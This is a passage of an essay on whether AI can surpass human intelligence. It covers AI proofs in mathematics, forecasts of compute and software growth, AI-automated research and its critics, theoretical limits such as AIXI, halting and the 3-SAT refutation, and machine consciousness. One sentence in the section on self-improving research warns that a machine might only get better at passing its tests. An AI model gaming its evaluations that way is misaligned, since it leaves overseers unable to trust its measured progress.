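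AlphaGo Zero got past that limit by training without human examples. It didn't need them because the rules of Go determine who has won, so its play could be scored without human judgment. Lean can similarly grade a model's proofs during reinforcement learning, so the model can improve without a teacher who is better at mathematics.

Some results also contradict what people had written. In August 2026 Alpöge and Claude constructed a complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere, answering a question from 1947. According to Quanta Magazine, mathematicians had struggled to find one partly because an influential 1996 paper claimed that no such structure could exist. A model that only repeated the consensus in its training data would have repeated that claim. The invariant subspace result also contradicted the most recent human claims about the problem.

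So the objection fails as a general rule, though it is still plausible for some kinds of work. Lean can't be used to judge whether a theorem is important, and it took a committee of physicists to notice that OpenAI's first formal theorem fell short of Yang–Mills theory. In history and law, where no program can check the answers, training can improve a model only as far as its human graders can recognise the improvement. People also posed all three mathematical problems above, and the concepts in the solutions came largely from human mathematics, though human mathematicians build on their predecessors too. No machine is yet known to have founded a new branch of mathematics, so the evidence doesn't settle whether one could.

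### What machines still do badly

The program Pelrine played lost to the same trick again and again. A human professional would have become suspicious after the first few defeats, but the program's weights were fixed, so it began every game with the same weakness. Deployed language models generally have fixed weights too.

Engineers partly make up for this with notes. Liu describes Danus, a system in which AI agents keep a shared record of the facts they have verified. Danus, using GPT-5.5, took about five days to solve a combinatorics problem that GPT-5.5 Pro had failed to solve alone. Notes can preserve a result, but they are a poor substitute for the judgement a researcher develops over years in a field, because much of that judgement can't be written down.

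Length alone no longer prevents machines from completing a project. In August 2026 a team of Claude agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in eleven days, and Anthropic says the only mathematics or code people wrote was a one-line statement of the goal. Genewein and colleagues mention another case, the conversion of 500,000 lines of software from one programming language to another in under two weeks. In both projects, a computer could test each piece of work along the way and the goal never changed.

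Without such tests, mistakes get through. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts containing 372 families of results, which a model had produced after attempting about 4,000 problems. About half were unverified at release, and within days OpenAI had withdrawn three and revised fourteen, according to Liu. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) reports that an AI checking system, OSVerify, found a significant error in every one of the 11 OpenAI preprints it checked. Human experts confirmed the errors, which OpenAI's own models had missed.

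Some of this weakness comes from how people use the models. Liu reports that three leading systems found nothing wrong with another paper in twelve rounds of review, while OSVerify found an error using an older model. OSVerify has one agent propose possible errors and another check whether they are real. Better ways of using models may therefore narrow the "growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended tasks that Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026).

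Machines are further behind in physical skill. Moravec pointed out in *Mind Children* that it is easier to make a computer play draughts like an adult than to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, simulated robots attempted 50 household chores, and the winning entry earned 26% of the available credit. People operating the same simulated robots by remote control had already recorded 10,000 successful demonstrations, so the robots' bodies were good enough and the difficulty was controlling them. That result is a year old, and robots have probably improved since. Clumsy robots don't refute Rees's conclusion, which is about thinking, but a machine that can't work in a laboratory has to rely on people for its experiments.

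A machine's best result is weaker evidence of its other abilities than a person's would be, because human abilities tend to go together. Anyone who can prove a difficult theorem can almost certainly also load a dishwasher and remember last week's conversation. The records described here also belong to several different systems. Some of these do only one thing, such as Stockfish, which plays chess, and DeepMind's weather model. Language models come closest to the breadth that Legg and Hutter's definition requires, since the same kind of model answers expert questions, proves theorems and persuades voters. They have passed the best people at some of these tasks without levelling off at the human level, but we still have to test them on each new task.

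## How much room for growth machines have left

Machines that have passed people at chess or mathematics could still be close to their own limit, but Rees and Livio wrote that the evolution of technological intelligence has barely begun. Nobody can test machines that don't exist yet, so researchers estimate how much more computation could become available and how much better software could become at using it.

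### How fast computation is growing

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. They assume that cheaper computing and higher spending together multiply raw computation by 3.75 a year. Josh You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly than that since 2024, by about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI, which published the figures, puts growth at about sixfold in 2023, when the success of ChatGPT set off a rush for Nvidia's chips. It sees some signs of a further slowdown, but these may only reflect a lull between generations of chips.

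The remaining factor, a threefold yearly gain from algorithms, is harder to measure. Researchers take an old result, such as the accuracy of a well-known image-recognition program from 2012, and work out how much less computation a newer method needs to match it. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates of threefold to sixfold a year. Multiplying these by You's figure of 2.5 gives yearly growth in effective compute of 7.5-fold to 15-fold.

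Growth in spending will have to slow first. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) reports that AI companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on chips and data centres. If the total is $500 billion and keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it will match the output of the world economy in about six years. Genewein and colleagues expect better chips and algorithms to make a given AI job at least four times cheaper each year, even if spending doesn't rise. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years.

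Current bottlenecks are weak evidence about the final limit. Li and Bye report that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, now holds back chip production, but manufacturers can build more factories. Better designs also increase capacity. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew much faster than its raw computing capacity, which grew 2.6-fold.

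### Adding up the room that is left

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Forethought, 2025), a self-described rough research note, gives the most explicit estimate of the final limit. It ignores laws, costs and other human constraints, and estimates how many orders of magnitude better software, better chips and more chips could each add to effective compute.

**Software.** Forethought estimated that a brain does 10²⁴ FLOPs of computation while a person grows up and learns, which matches Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOPs a second over about 30 years. It then assumed that the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would be as large as the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which would mean OpenAI trains GPT-6 with 10²⁹ FLOPs. If each of GPT-6's computations were as useful as one of the brain's, the brain would have learned with 100,000 times less computation, so software would have room to become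 at least 100,000 times more efficient.

GPT-6 now exists, and OpenAI almost certainly used far less computation than that. According to 3DM's *GPT-6启用了10万个英伟达顶级AI显卡训练 下一代或增至40万* (2026), a report on a Chinese games site, OpenAI's Greg Brockman said that training took more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. Suppose that these chips are as fast as B200s, and that they ran at 40% of their top speed for 100 days:

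100,000 × 2.2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 8 × 10²⁶ FLOPs

The same chips would need about 36 years to reach 10²⁹. With 10²⁷ as a round figure for GPT-6, the gap between the model and the brain shrinks from five orders of magnitude to three. With Carlsmith's range for the brain, the gap could be anywhere from one to five orders of magnitude. Either OpenAI has already used up some of the room for growth that Forethought estimated, or Forethought's estimate was too high.

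Forethought added another four to ten orders of magnitude for software that learns better than a brain, using numbers from Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden. One of their reasons is that brains get too little training for their size. By Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a network with as many parameters as the brain has synapses should learn from about 2 × 10¹⁵ tokens, but 30 years contain only 10⁹ seconds. People also spend little of that time in focused study, and evolution had to build brains from cells. These are good reasons to think better learning is possible, but the range of four to ten is a judgement that doesn't follow from them. It makes up more than half of Forethought's midpoint of 12 for software.

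Forethought estimated that present chips perform about 10¹³ FLOPs per joule. The Landauer limit allows about 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule, and an 8-bit operation needs roughly ten of them, which gives a maximum of about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs per joule. Chips could therefore become about three million times more efficient, a gain of 6.5 orders of magnitude. Epoch AI estimated that current methods of making chips can deliver only about two of those orders of magnitude.

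This is the firmest part of the estimate because it compares a measured quantity with a physical limit, but it still depends on how close engineers can get to that limit. If Cannell is right that a reliable switch must use about fifty times the Landauer minimum, just under five orders of magnitude of improvement remain. If engineers can build reversible computers, the limit could be higher than Forethought's.

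However, chip efficiency is well past its early stage. ENIAC, an American computer completed in 1945, did about 5,000 additions a second on roughly 150 kilowatts, or one addition for every 30 joules. Efficiency has since improved by more than 14 orders of magnitude, over twice as many as conventional designs have left.

**Production.** AI chips used between 0.1% and 0.3% of the world's electricity when Forethought made its estimate. Forethought supposed that this share could grow a hundredfold and that solar power on Earth could multiply the world's energy supply by 3,000. Together these would let the power used by AI chips grow 300,000-fold, or about five orders of magnitude. Capturing all of the Sun's output would add another nine.

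The starting share is based on measurements, but the figure of 3,000 is extreme. The world generates about 3.4 trillion watts of electricity on average. Solar panels that convert a fifth of sunlight into electricity would have to catch about half the light that reaches the Earth's surface, including the oceans, to produce 3,000 times as much. If the world generated ten times as much electricity as now and AI used 10% to 30% of it, production would add about three orders of magnitude.

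| Source of growth | Forethought's figure (orders of magnitude) | Basis | Figure after the changes above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that learns as efficiently as a brain | 5 | An assumption about GPT-6 and a rough estimate for the brain | 3 |
| Software that learns more efficiently than a brain | 4 to 10 | Judgement | 4 to 10 |
| Better chips | 6 | A measurement, a law of physics and a guess about erasures | 5 |
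| More chips, powered on Earth | 5 | A measured share of electricity and a guess about its growth | 3 |
| More chips, powered by the whole Sun | 9 | The Sun's measured output, with no account of how to capture it | 9 |

Forethought's total for Earth is 23 orders of magnitude, or 32 with the whole Sun. The changes above reduce the total for Earth to about 18, using the middle of the range for software. Even if software never learned more efficiently than a brain does, about 11 would remain. That is enough for effective compute to double more than 36 times, whereas under the wiring models a primate brain could double in volume only once or perhaps one and a half times. Even if the estimate were wrong by several orders of magnitude, machines would still have far more room to grow.

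### Why a trillion times the computation is not a trillion times the intelligence

Intelligence has no natural unit, so it is unclear what a trillion times as much of it would mean. IQ only ranks people against one another, so an IQ of 140 does not mean twice the intelligence of an IQ of 70.

On some tasks, a huge increase in computation achieves very little. A machine that opens a combination lock by trying every code needs ten times as much computation for each extra digit, so 18 orders of magnitude more would let it open a lock with only 18 more digits. Genewein and colleagues point out that brute-force search fails in almost every realistic problem, including chess, and that programs improved mainly by learning which possibilities to ignore. Such discoveries account for part of the growth in effective compute, but one that helps with chess may not help with biology.

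Scaling laws can't be used to calculate how much intelligence more computation would add, either. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, 18 tenfold increases in computation would eliminate all but about 0.2% of the avoidable loss. Models near that point would have almost the same loss, even if their abilities differed greatly.

More computation reliably lets AI systems run faster and in greater numbers. Genewein and colleagues imagine millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today's, and find it hard to deny that together they would be superintelligent. In Bostrom's terms, that would be speed and collective superintelligence. The gap in Rees's comparison with a mouse and string theory also requires quality superintelligence, which more computation doesn't guarantee.

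### Whether machines can do the research themselves

Machines will grow into the remaining room only if someone keeps making discoveries, which tend to get harder to make. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, reports that the number of researchers needed to keep chips improving has risen 18-fold since the 1970s.

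AI might reverse this trend by supplying the researchers. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked what would happen if AI systems did all the research on AI software, using a fixed number of chips. Their answer depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

Suppose that one doubling of software efficiency takes 12 months. The same chips can then run twice as many AI researchers. If r is 1, the next doubling takes twice as much research, so twice as many researchers again finish it in 12 months. If r is 0.5, the next doubling takes four times as much research and lasts 24 months. If r is 2, it takes only 1.41 times as much and lasts about 8.5 months. In general:

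length of each doubling = length of the last one × 2^(1/r − 1)

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 | 192 |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | 3 |

Progress therefore speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when r is below 1. With r at 2, software would improve by ten orders of magnitude, or 33 doublings, in about three and a half years. With r at 0.5, the tenth doubling alone would take 512 years, so software would in practice stop far short of its limit unless people added more chips.

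The chip industry shows that r can be well above 1 even while ideas get harder to find. The number of researchers rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times, so r was about 5. For the US economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues' figures imply an r of only about a third. Davidson and Houlden thought r for AI software could be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.6, which leaves open whether progress would speed up or fade.

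The example also assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much research. AI researchers need chips both to think and to run experiments, so if the supply is fixed, many of them might have to wait. Genewein and colleagues expect the experiments to keep getting larger. They also worry about what they call the evaluation problem. A machine that improves itself needs a way to tell whether each change made it better, and nobody knows how to measure general ability well above the human level. Without such a measure, the machine might only get better at passing its tests.

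In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad gives a broader critique of the idea that machines will improve themselves faster and faster until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks this claim needs unusually strong evidence, because growth that keeps accelerating is rare and usually runs into some limit. Good ideas get harder to find, and bottlenecks and physical constraints also make such growth less likely. Genewein and colleagues agree that sustained growth of this kind is a strong assumption, and they expect it to follow an S-shaped curve eventually. But they think it is unknown where the curve would flatten, and that could be far above the human level.

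Thorstad's remaining objection bears more directly on how far machines can go. He argues that computing power has grown exponentially while performance in fields such as chess and weather forecasting has improved only at a roughly steady rate. That is true on the usual scales, but chess ratings are logarithmic. Each 400-point gain multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. The objection therefore works well against anyone who equates a million times the computation with a million times the intelligence, but it doesn't show that the gains become small.

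### The forecasters and their critics

AI companies may soon provide a direct test of r. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, converted into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by October 2026.

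They responded by moving their forecasts forward. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define this as roughly when a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

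Their methods give dates between February 2027 and the middle of 2028, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The earliest date comes from adjusting their model to match METR's estimate, and other dates come from extending trends in Anthropic's own reports. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the main input. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The group has also overestimated the pace of progress before. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their earlier scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75%.

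In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect people and institutions to set the pace at which AI changes society. An AI system might design a promising drug in a day, but clinical trials would still take years. They don't treat such delays as permanent, and want researchers to look for ways to speed up trials. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that the transformation would be slow, comparing AI with electricity and the internet.

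Most of this disagreement is about speed. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, and slow hospitals or cautious regulators don't put an upper limit on what a machine can work out. If r turns out to be below 1, progress will depend on how fast companies can add chips, and it may take decades instead of years. Rees allowed for centuries, so his conclusion would still hold. It would be in doubt only if progress stopped altogether, for example because governments permanently limited how powerful AI could become.

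Part of the dispute concerns how far machines can go. Many tests of whether AI can automate research use tasks whose answers a program can check. Kapoor and colleagues instead asked leading AI agents to carry out open-ended research and write papers, which expert reviewers clearly rejected. Lifland and colleagues expect machines to learn to judge which experiments are worth running, the missing skill they call research taste. Their simplest forecast extends the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line. If that improvement continues, machines could find the better algorithms that account for more than half of the 18 orders of magnitude left on Earth. If it stalls, people would have to find those algorithms, and extra computation would go mainly into running more copies of machines that work fast but choose problems badly.

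## Limits that more intelligence may not remove

Even a machine with unlimited computation and the best possible algorithms would fail at some tasks. Theorists have described such a machine, and it has the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's scale of intelligence.

### The most intelligent possible agent

An agent's score on that scale is its average performance on every task that a computer could simulate, with simpler tasks counting for more:

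Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

π is the agent and μ is an environment with its own goal. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. Σ means adding up the results for every environment. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million.

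AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter devised, gets the highest possible score. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world and initially gives simpler ones a higher probability. After each observation, it raises the probability of the hypotheses that predicted it and lowers the rest, then takes the action with the highest expected long-run reward. After seeing the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8, AIXI would give a high probability to 16 coming next, because "keep doubling" is a very short program. It would also give a small probability to 15, because 1, 2, 4, 8 and 15 are the most pieces you can get from a cake with zero, one, two, three and four straight cuts. Genewein and colleagues note that a specialised program can still beat AIXI on a particular set of tests, but AIXI would eventually overtake it as the tests became broader.

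Nobody can build AIXI, because working out K means finding the shortest program that produces a given result, and some programs run forever without producing anything. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can always tell which programs will stop. Suppose one could, and call it H. A programmer could then write a program D that runs H on D itself, then runs forever if H's answer is that D stops, and stops otherwise. H's answer about D would be wrong, so H can't exist.

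Programs that approximate AIXI exist in theory, and they improve with more computation. The simplest try every program up to a certain length, and each extra bit of length doubles the number of programs, so steady improvement takes exponentially more computation. Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a language model to predict text is a rough, practical version of AIXI's method of prediction.

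The formula doesn't refer to people, so the human level is one point on a continuous scale, with no special reason for machines to stop there. But nobody can calculate how far that point is from the top, and the theory gives little practical guidance on how to make machines more intelligent. Genewein and colleagues compare it to thermodynamics, which sets limits on engines without explaining how to build a good one. An average over all computable worlds may also be a poor guide to success in ours, and its weights depend on the programming language used to measure program length.

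### Questions that no single method can answer

Turing's result applies to any mind that works by following an algorithm. Kurt Gödel had proved a related limit in 1931. Any consistent set of axioms that covers basic arithmetic, and that a computer could list, leaves some true statements unprovable. People escape these limits only if brains do something no computer can, as the physicist Roger Penrose has proposed.

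But Turing ruled out only a single method that works for every program. People and machines can still settle particular cases, and more intelligent ones can probably settle more of them. For example, a programmer can write a program that searches for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis and stops if it finds one. Alpöge and Claude's proof shows that this program will run forever.

### Problems that take too long

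Other problems are solvable in principle by trying every possibility, but there are too many to try. Suppose you are choosing guests for a party, and your friends give you a list of conditions such as "invite Anna, or invite Ben, or leave out Carla". Each condition has three parts, and at least one has to hold. Deciding whether any guest list meets all the conditions is called 3-SAT. With 100 possible guests there are 2¹⁰⁰ lists, and a computer checking 10¹⁵ of them a second would need about 40 million years to try them all.

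Computer scientists call a problem easy, or in P, if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size, such as n² or n³. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. 3-SAT is in NP, and a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other problem in NP. The P versus NP question is whether such a method exists. Most experts think none does, but nobody has proved it.

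In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Under it, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables (the guests in this example) and c is some fixed number above zero. If c were one third, every three extra guests would double this minimum. In a still stronger version, as the conditions get longer, no algorithm does much better than trying every list.

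OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced on 26 October 2026 that an AI model had refuted the hypothesis. Anthropic published its own refutation a day later. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October, with no human input, while writing 14 million tokens. Both algorithms count all the solutions, and both take at most this many steps, for some constant C:

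2^(C × n × log log n ÷ √log n)

Since √log n eventually outgrows log log n, the exponent eventually falls below cn for any c you choose.

Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, explains where the square root comes from. Anthropic's algorithm turns the conditions into a network of tables joined by links, so that the number of solutions is a sum over every possible setting of the links. It rewrites that sum as a combination of simpler pieces, some with minus signs, and computes each piece in the quickest order. Then it merges groups of tables and repeats. Each round squares the number of tables, which doubles the logarithm of that number, and divides the exponent by √2. The saving therefore grows extremely slowly, as the square root of a logarithm. With a million variables and C set to 1, the exponent would be about 97% of n.

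The real constants are much worse. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (the individual conditions). The observable universe contains about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. Majdoddin improved Anthropic's algorithm, but even for formulas with as many clauses as variables, it would beat the best known methods only above roughly 2⁴²⁰ clauses. He also proved that a broad class of similar algorithms, including all the known constructions, can't beat those methods on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

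### Which barriers fell

The refutation matters more for theory, because researchers had used the hypothesis to show that many other problems were hard. Lance Fortnow's blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) lists some of the results that lost their support. One was that exponential time is needed to solve Clique, the problem of finding the largest group of people who all know one another. Another implied that no algorithm could find such a group of a given size much faster than by checking every group of that size. Fortnow adds that these conclusions could still be true even though the hypothesis is false.

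Some of these supposed limits are definitely false. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) notes that the new algorithms also give faster-than-exponential methods for Independent Set, the problem of finding the largest group of people who are all strangers. Clique is the same problem with friends and strangers swapped, so it can also be solved in faster-than-exponential time. The speedup doesn't extend to every problem. If the chosen group has to form a connected network, the natural way to write that condition in 3-SAT takes about n log n variables, and the extra variables cancel the speedup.

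Most of the other barriers need only a small correction. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) returns to a weaker hypothesis from 1990, that no algorithm for this kind of problem can reduce the exponent from n to n^0.99, or to any other fixed power below 1. The new algorithms don't come close to that. For the shortest tour of n points on a flat map, the stronger hypothesis ruled out any exponent that grows more slowly than n^0.5, and the 1990 hypothesis still rules out n^0.49. With 10,000 points, n^0.5 is 100 and n^0.49 is about 91.

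In the same month, AI overturned two other well-known beliefs about how many steps a problem requires. The first was that finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers takes about n² steps. Gasarch reports in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) that Anthropic's algorithm takes about n^1.9992. Ignoring constants, that saves about 1% of the work on a million numbers. The second was that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n points on a network takes about n³ steps. The new exponent is 2.9995.

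Gasarch had written two years earlier that the evidence for all three beliefs was mostly that many people had tried and failed to find faster methods. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Fortnow had thought that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove such assumptions soon. Repeated human failure turned out to be weak evidence of a limit on machines. But in October OpenAI also released a machine's proof of the unique games conjecture, which implies that some problems are hard even to solve approximately.

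P versus NP remains open because the new algorithms are still far slower than any fixed power of n. They also don't help with every problem in NP. Fortnow gives the example of the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a set of cities, where the best general method still takes roughly 2ⁿ steps. Rewriting that problem as 3-SAT adds so many variables that the new algorithm would be slower than the old method. In *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026), he wrote that none of the 372 families of results OpenAI released in October brought an answer to P versus NP closer.

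The case that P and NP differ is also stronger than the case for the beliefs that were later disproved. As Gasarch points out, a fast method for 3-SAT would make thousands of apparently unrelated problems easy at once. Fortnow believes a proof will need new techniques that AI won't find on its own, though he has given up predicting what AI will prove next.

### Why hard problems often get solved anyway

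All these results concern the worst case. An algorithm that is slow on a few strange inputs may be quick on the ones people care about. Engineers routinely solve 3-SAT problems with hundreds of thousands of variables when they check chip designs. Their programs guess a value for one variable and follow the consequences. When the programs reach a contradiction, they add a condition that prevents the same mistake elsewhere. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the October algorithm will never beat programs of this kind.

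Travelling salesman problems show the same gap. In 2006 David Applegate and colleagues found a tour of 85,900 points from a chip design and proved that no tour was shorter, although a method that takes 2ⁿ steps would be hopeless at that size. A delivery company would be happy with a route 1% longer than the best. Fortnow can think of few practical problems, apart from breaking codes, that still require P to equal NP. Codes are different because their designers choose keys at random so that attackers have no pattern to exploit.

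Proofs of hardness rarely show that a particular achievement is out of reach. Genewein and colleagues likewise say that we can't tell from their whole list of fundamental limits whether a superintelligence could, for example, cure ageing.

### Missing facts and slow experiments

Intelligence can reduce, but not eliminate, the evidence needed to answer a question. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 batches of seed carries a fungus that becomes visible only after a season's growth. A farmer who plants one batch a year could need 1,023 years to find it. A better planner numbers the batches in binary, using ten digits, and sows ten plots in a single year. The first plot gets seed from every batch with a 1 as its first digit, the second from every batch with a 1 as its second digit, and so on. The infected plots show which digits of the bad batch's number are 1s, and the rest are 0s.

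No mind could reliably do it with nine plots, because nine yes-or-no results have only 512 possible patterns. Nor could any mind finish before the fungus appears without a test that works sooner or an accurate simulation of the fungus. Genewein and colleagues expect experiments on weather, living things and economies to stay slow because these are hard to simulate precisely enough. The planner still cut the time from centuries to a year, so ordinary performance can fall far short of the limit.

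Forecasting has a stricter limit when small errors grow exponentially, as they do in a chaotic system. If e is the error in the starting measurements, λ the rate at which it grows, and Δ the error that makes a forecast useless, the forecast lasts for:

T = ln(Δ ÷ e) ÷ λ

Measuring ten times as accurately adds ln(10) ÷ λ to the forecast, however good the measurements already were. Suppose that errors double every two days and that a temperature forecast is useless once it is 5 °C out:

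| Starting error | Length of useful forecast |
|---|---|
| 0.5 °C | 6.6 days |
| 0.05 °C | 13.3 days |
| 0.005 °C | 19.9 days |
| 0.0005 °C | 26.6 days |

Each tenfold improvement in measurement accuracy adds 6.6 days to the forecast. A forecast for 100 days ahead would need measurements accurate to about four quadrillionths of a degree. Real weather is probably harder to predict, because errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large storms. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that this could limit detailed forecasts to a few weeks, however small the starting errors.

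A more intelligent forecaster can get closer to this limit, as DeepMind's hurricane model did, but can't pass it by thinking harder. Some predictions are still possible in a chaotic system, and anyone can forecast that London will be colder next January than next July. Some problems can also be managed without a forecast. A pilot can't predict each gust of wind but can correct for it as it comes.

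### Tasks with a low ceiling

Even a child can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly. Perfect play is harder in draughts, but the best people came close to it. Marion Tinsley lost fewer than ten serious games in his roughly 40 years as the leading player. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that draughts ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly. In Go, by contrast, the best professionals turned out to be far below what was possible. Nobody could have worked out these differences from the strength of the best human players alone.

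In many everyday tasks, as in noughts and crosses, people can already achieve the best possible result. If someone adds up a restaurant bill correctly, a more intelligent machine can only do it faster or more cheaply. But such tasks are usually part of a larger one with more room for improvement, such as running the restaurant profitably.

### Arguments that there is little above us

The physicist David Deutsch, in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), argued that people can already understand anything that can be explained. A general-purpose computer can run any program, given enough time and memory, and Deutsch thinks that people can similarly keep guessing at explanations, criticising them and improving them with no built-in limit. If he is right, a machine could differ from us only in speed and memory, and we can increase both by using computers.

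However, differences in speed and memory can be enormous. A person with pen and paper could carry out every step of an AI program, but at one operation a second they would need about 70 million years to do what Nvidia's B200 chip does in one second. Human thinking also may not be universal in Deutsch's sense. A chess program can't do your taxes, even though the laptop it runs on can run any program. Deutsch's best evidence is the success of human physics, which Rees also found remarkable. If Deutsch is right, Rees's comparison with a monkey fails because we could eventually understand a machine's insights, though machines could still find them long before we do.

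François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC puzzles, argued in a 2017 essay that intelligence is always adapted to a situation. A human brain suits a human body and society and would be of little use in an octopus. He cited a theorem that no problem-solving method beats any other when you average over all possible problems. He also argued that most of our ability comes from our surroundings, including language, books and other people, so a better brain on its own would achieve little.

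The theorem gives equal weight to worlds with no patterns, where past experience is useless. Our world has patterns, and a machine needs only to be better than people at finding them. The brain also matters, not just its surroundings. In the 1930s the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised a chimpanzee alongside their baby son for nine months, but the chimpanzee never learned to speak. Machines can also share our surroundings, since language models learn from the same books we do. Chollet's argument works best against the idea that a mind could become superintelligent in isolation, without data or experiments.

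Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, argued in 2017 against ranking minds on a single scale of intelligence. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it hid thousands of nuts, which few people could do. Kelly expected many kinds of machine mind, each with its own strengths, because no design can be best at everything. He saw no evidence that intelligence could grow without limit, and he criticised the assumption that thinking alone can solve problems that need experiments.

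Kelly is right about experiments, and probably right that every kind of ability has some limit. But even if intelligence can't be measured on a single scale, a machine could overtake us by being better at each of a thousand separate skills, just as a modern car is faster, safer and more comfortable than a 1910 one. Designs involve trade-offs only when resources are fixed, and machines can have far more power and memory than a brain. They can also combine several specialised programs.

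In his 2024 Philosophy Now essay *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, Miles argues that natural intelligence has two hard limits. The first is that clever animals are better at cheating one another, so their co-operative groups stay small. Chimpanzees rarely live in groups of more than a hundred, which is too few to develop writing or scholarship. Humans got past this limit through language and shared ideas, which hold together groups of thousands or millions. But Miles thinks they then reached the second limit, because culture took over from genes and natural selection no longer favoured greater intelligence. He concludes that evolution can't produce minds much more intelligent than ours anywhere in the universe, and that aliens would have an average IQ of around 100.

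One species is very little evidence for a rule about the whole universe. The ancient DNA results also suggest that selection kept acting on genes linked to cognitive ability long after culture began. Culture could even favor intelligence, if clever people gained wealth or status and raised more children. Even if Miles is right, his ceilings apply only to what natural selection favors. An engineer can try to build a more intelligent machine whether or not intelligence helps anyone leave more descendants.

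## Whether intelligence depends on living tissue

An engineer's freedom from natural selection would not help if only living tissue could be intelligent. Rees assumed that intelligence was possible in other materials. Much of the recent debate, though, is about whether machines could be conscious. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) distinguishes consciousness from intelligence. He follows Legg and Hutter in defining intelligence by what a system can do. A system is conscious if it feels like something to be that system, as it probably does for a bat and probably doesn't for a stone.

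### Functionalism

Those who think a mind could exist in another material usually appeal to functionalism, the view that mental states depend on what a system does, not on what it is made of. To a functionalist, pain is whatever state results from injury and makes a creature wince, complain and avoid the cause. On this view, a silicon circuit in a state with the same causes and effects would also be in pain. Computational functionalists go further, holding that performing the right computations is enough for a mind.

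Addition is an easy case because, as Klatzmann and Doerig (2026) point out in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, people add numbers with living cells and calculators do it without them. Functionalists don't have to believe that every material would work, because some can't be organised in the right way.

### Chalmers's arguments from emulation and evolution

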